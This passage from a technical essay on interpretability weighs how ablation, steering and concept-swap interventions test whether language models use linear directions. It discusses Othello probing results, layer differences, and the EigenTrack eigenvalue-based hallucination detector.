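To test whether a model uses an outlier's direction for gender, one can remove that direction from the model's internal vectors. If the model uses it, the model should get worse at choosing between "he" and "she" but not at unrelated tasks. Worse performance across all tasks is weak evidence, because removing any direction with a large variance can disrupt a model. A fair comparison would remove other directions with the same variance. If removing the direction changes nothing, the model may still use gender information, because it could have a second copy elsewhere (author's argument).

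Adding the direction tests whether later layers respond to it. Lee and colleagues describe a case in Claude 3 Sonnet where strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge led the model to write about the bridge. Such a response proves that the direction can influence the output, but not that it has the same role in ordinary text, especially if the added vector is much longer than any that normally occurs.

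The third intervention replaces one value of a concept with another, as Merullo and colleagues do in their causality test. The edited vector is meant to resemble a vector the model would produce for a different subject, so the test keeps the model closer to its normal operation.

Its results show that a model's accuracy on a relation can differ from how well a linear map captures that relation. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. These stars and constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model must recall many of them in a way that the linear map does not capture. For national dishes, at one point in training, 65% of edits worked but only 42% of answers were correct.

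Combining this test with the spectrum of difference vectors would show how the detection of a direction relates to the model's use of it. At each checkpoint, an analyst would find the top singular vector of the differences for a set of word pairs, swap the two words' components along it, and record how the model's predictions change. If the swap affects predictions long before the outlier appears, the threshold reflects the analyst's difficulty in detecting the direction rather than a change in the model (author's suggestion).

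### Why an embedding table is not enough

A token's row in the embedding matrix is the same in every sentence. Later layers combine it with the context and can weaken a direction that was prominent in the matrix or create one that was absent from it.

For example, one model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, and a move in Othello can flip the opponent's stones. Lee and colleagues recount that linear classifiers using the model's internal vectors distinguished black stones from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Classifiers that distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Which stones belong to the current player changes with every turn, so a table with a fixed vector for each move could not contain this distinction (author's argument).

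Results also differ between layers of the same model. For sentiment and toxic language, Lee and colleagues report that classifiers and steering work best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. The main theoretical explanations of why concepts should be linear cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix, but many of the experiments use the middle layers.

The spiked model is harder to apply to an activation matrix, because the internal vectors of successive tokens share most of their context, so the rows are far from independent. In *EigenTrack*, Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) still use the Marchenko-Pastur law as a baseline for such matrices. They stack the vectors of recent tokens from several layers and compute statistics of the eigenvalues, which a small classifier uses to detect hallucinations (made-up answers). They expected factual text to produce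 clear outliers and hallucinated text to look more like noise.

In their example from a 3-billion-parameter LLaMa model, the hallucinated text did lie closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law, but its leading eigenvalues were larger than those of factual text. Its median eigenvalue was also higher, so a general increase in variance may have raised the leading eigenvalues without making them stand out more (author's interpretation). A large eigenvalue is therefore evidence of more structure only if it stands out from the bulk of the same matrix's eigenvalues.

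The best version of the classifier scored between 0.82 and 0.94 across models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But Ettori and colleagues produced the hallucinated answers by asking questions unrelated to the passage, so the classifier may partly be recognizing mismatched questions. Its success also doesn't identify a direction for truth, because it receives only eigenvalues and quantities computed from them, which stay the same when all the internal vectors rotate together (author's argument).
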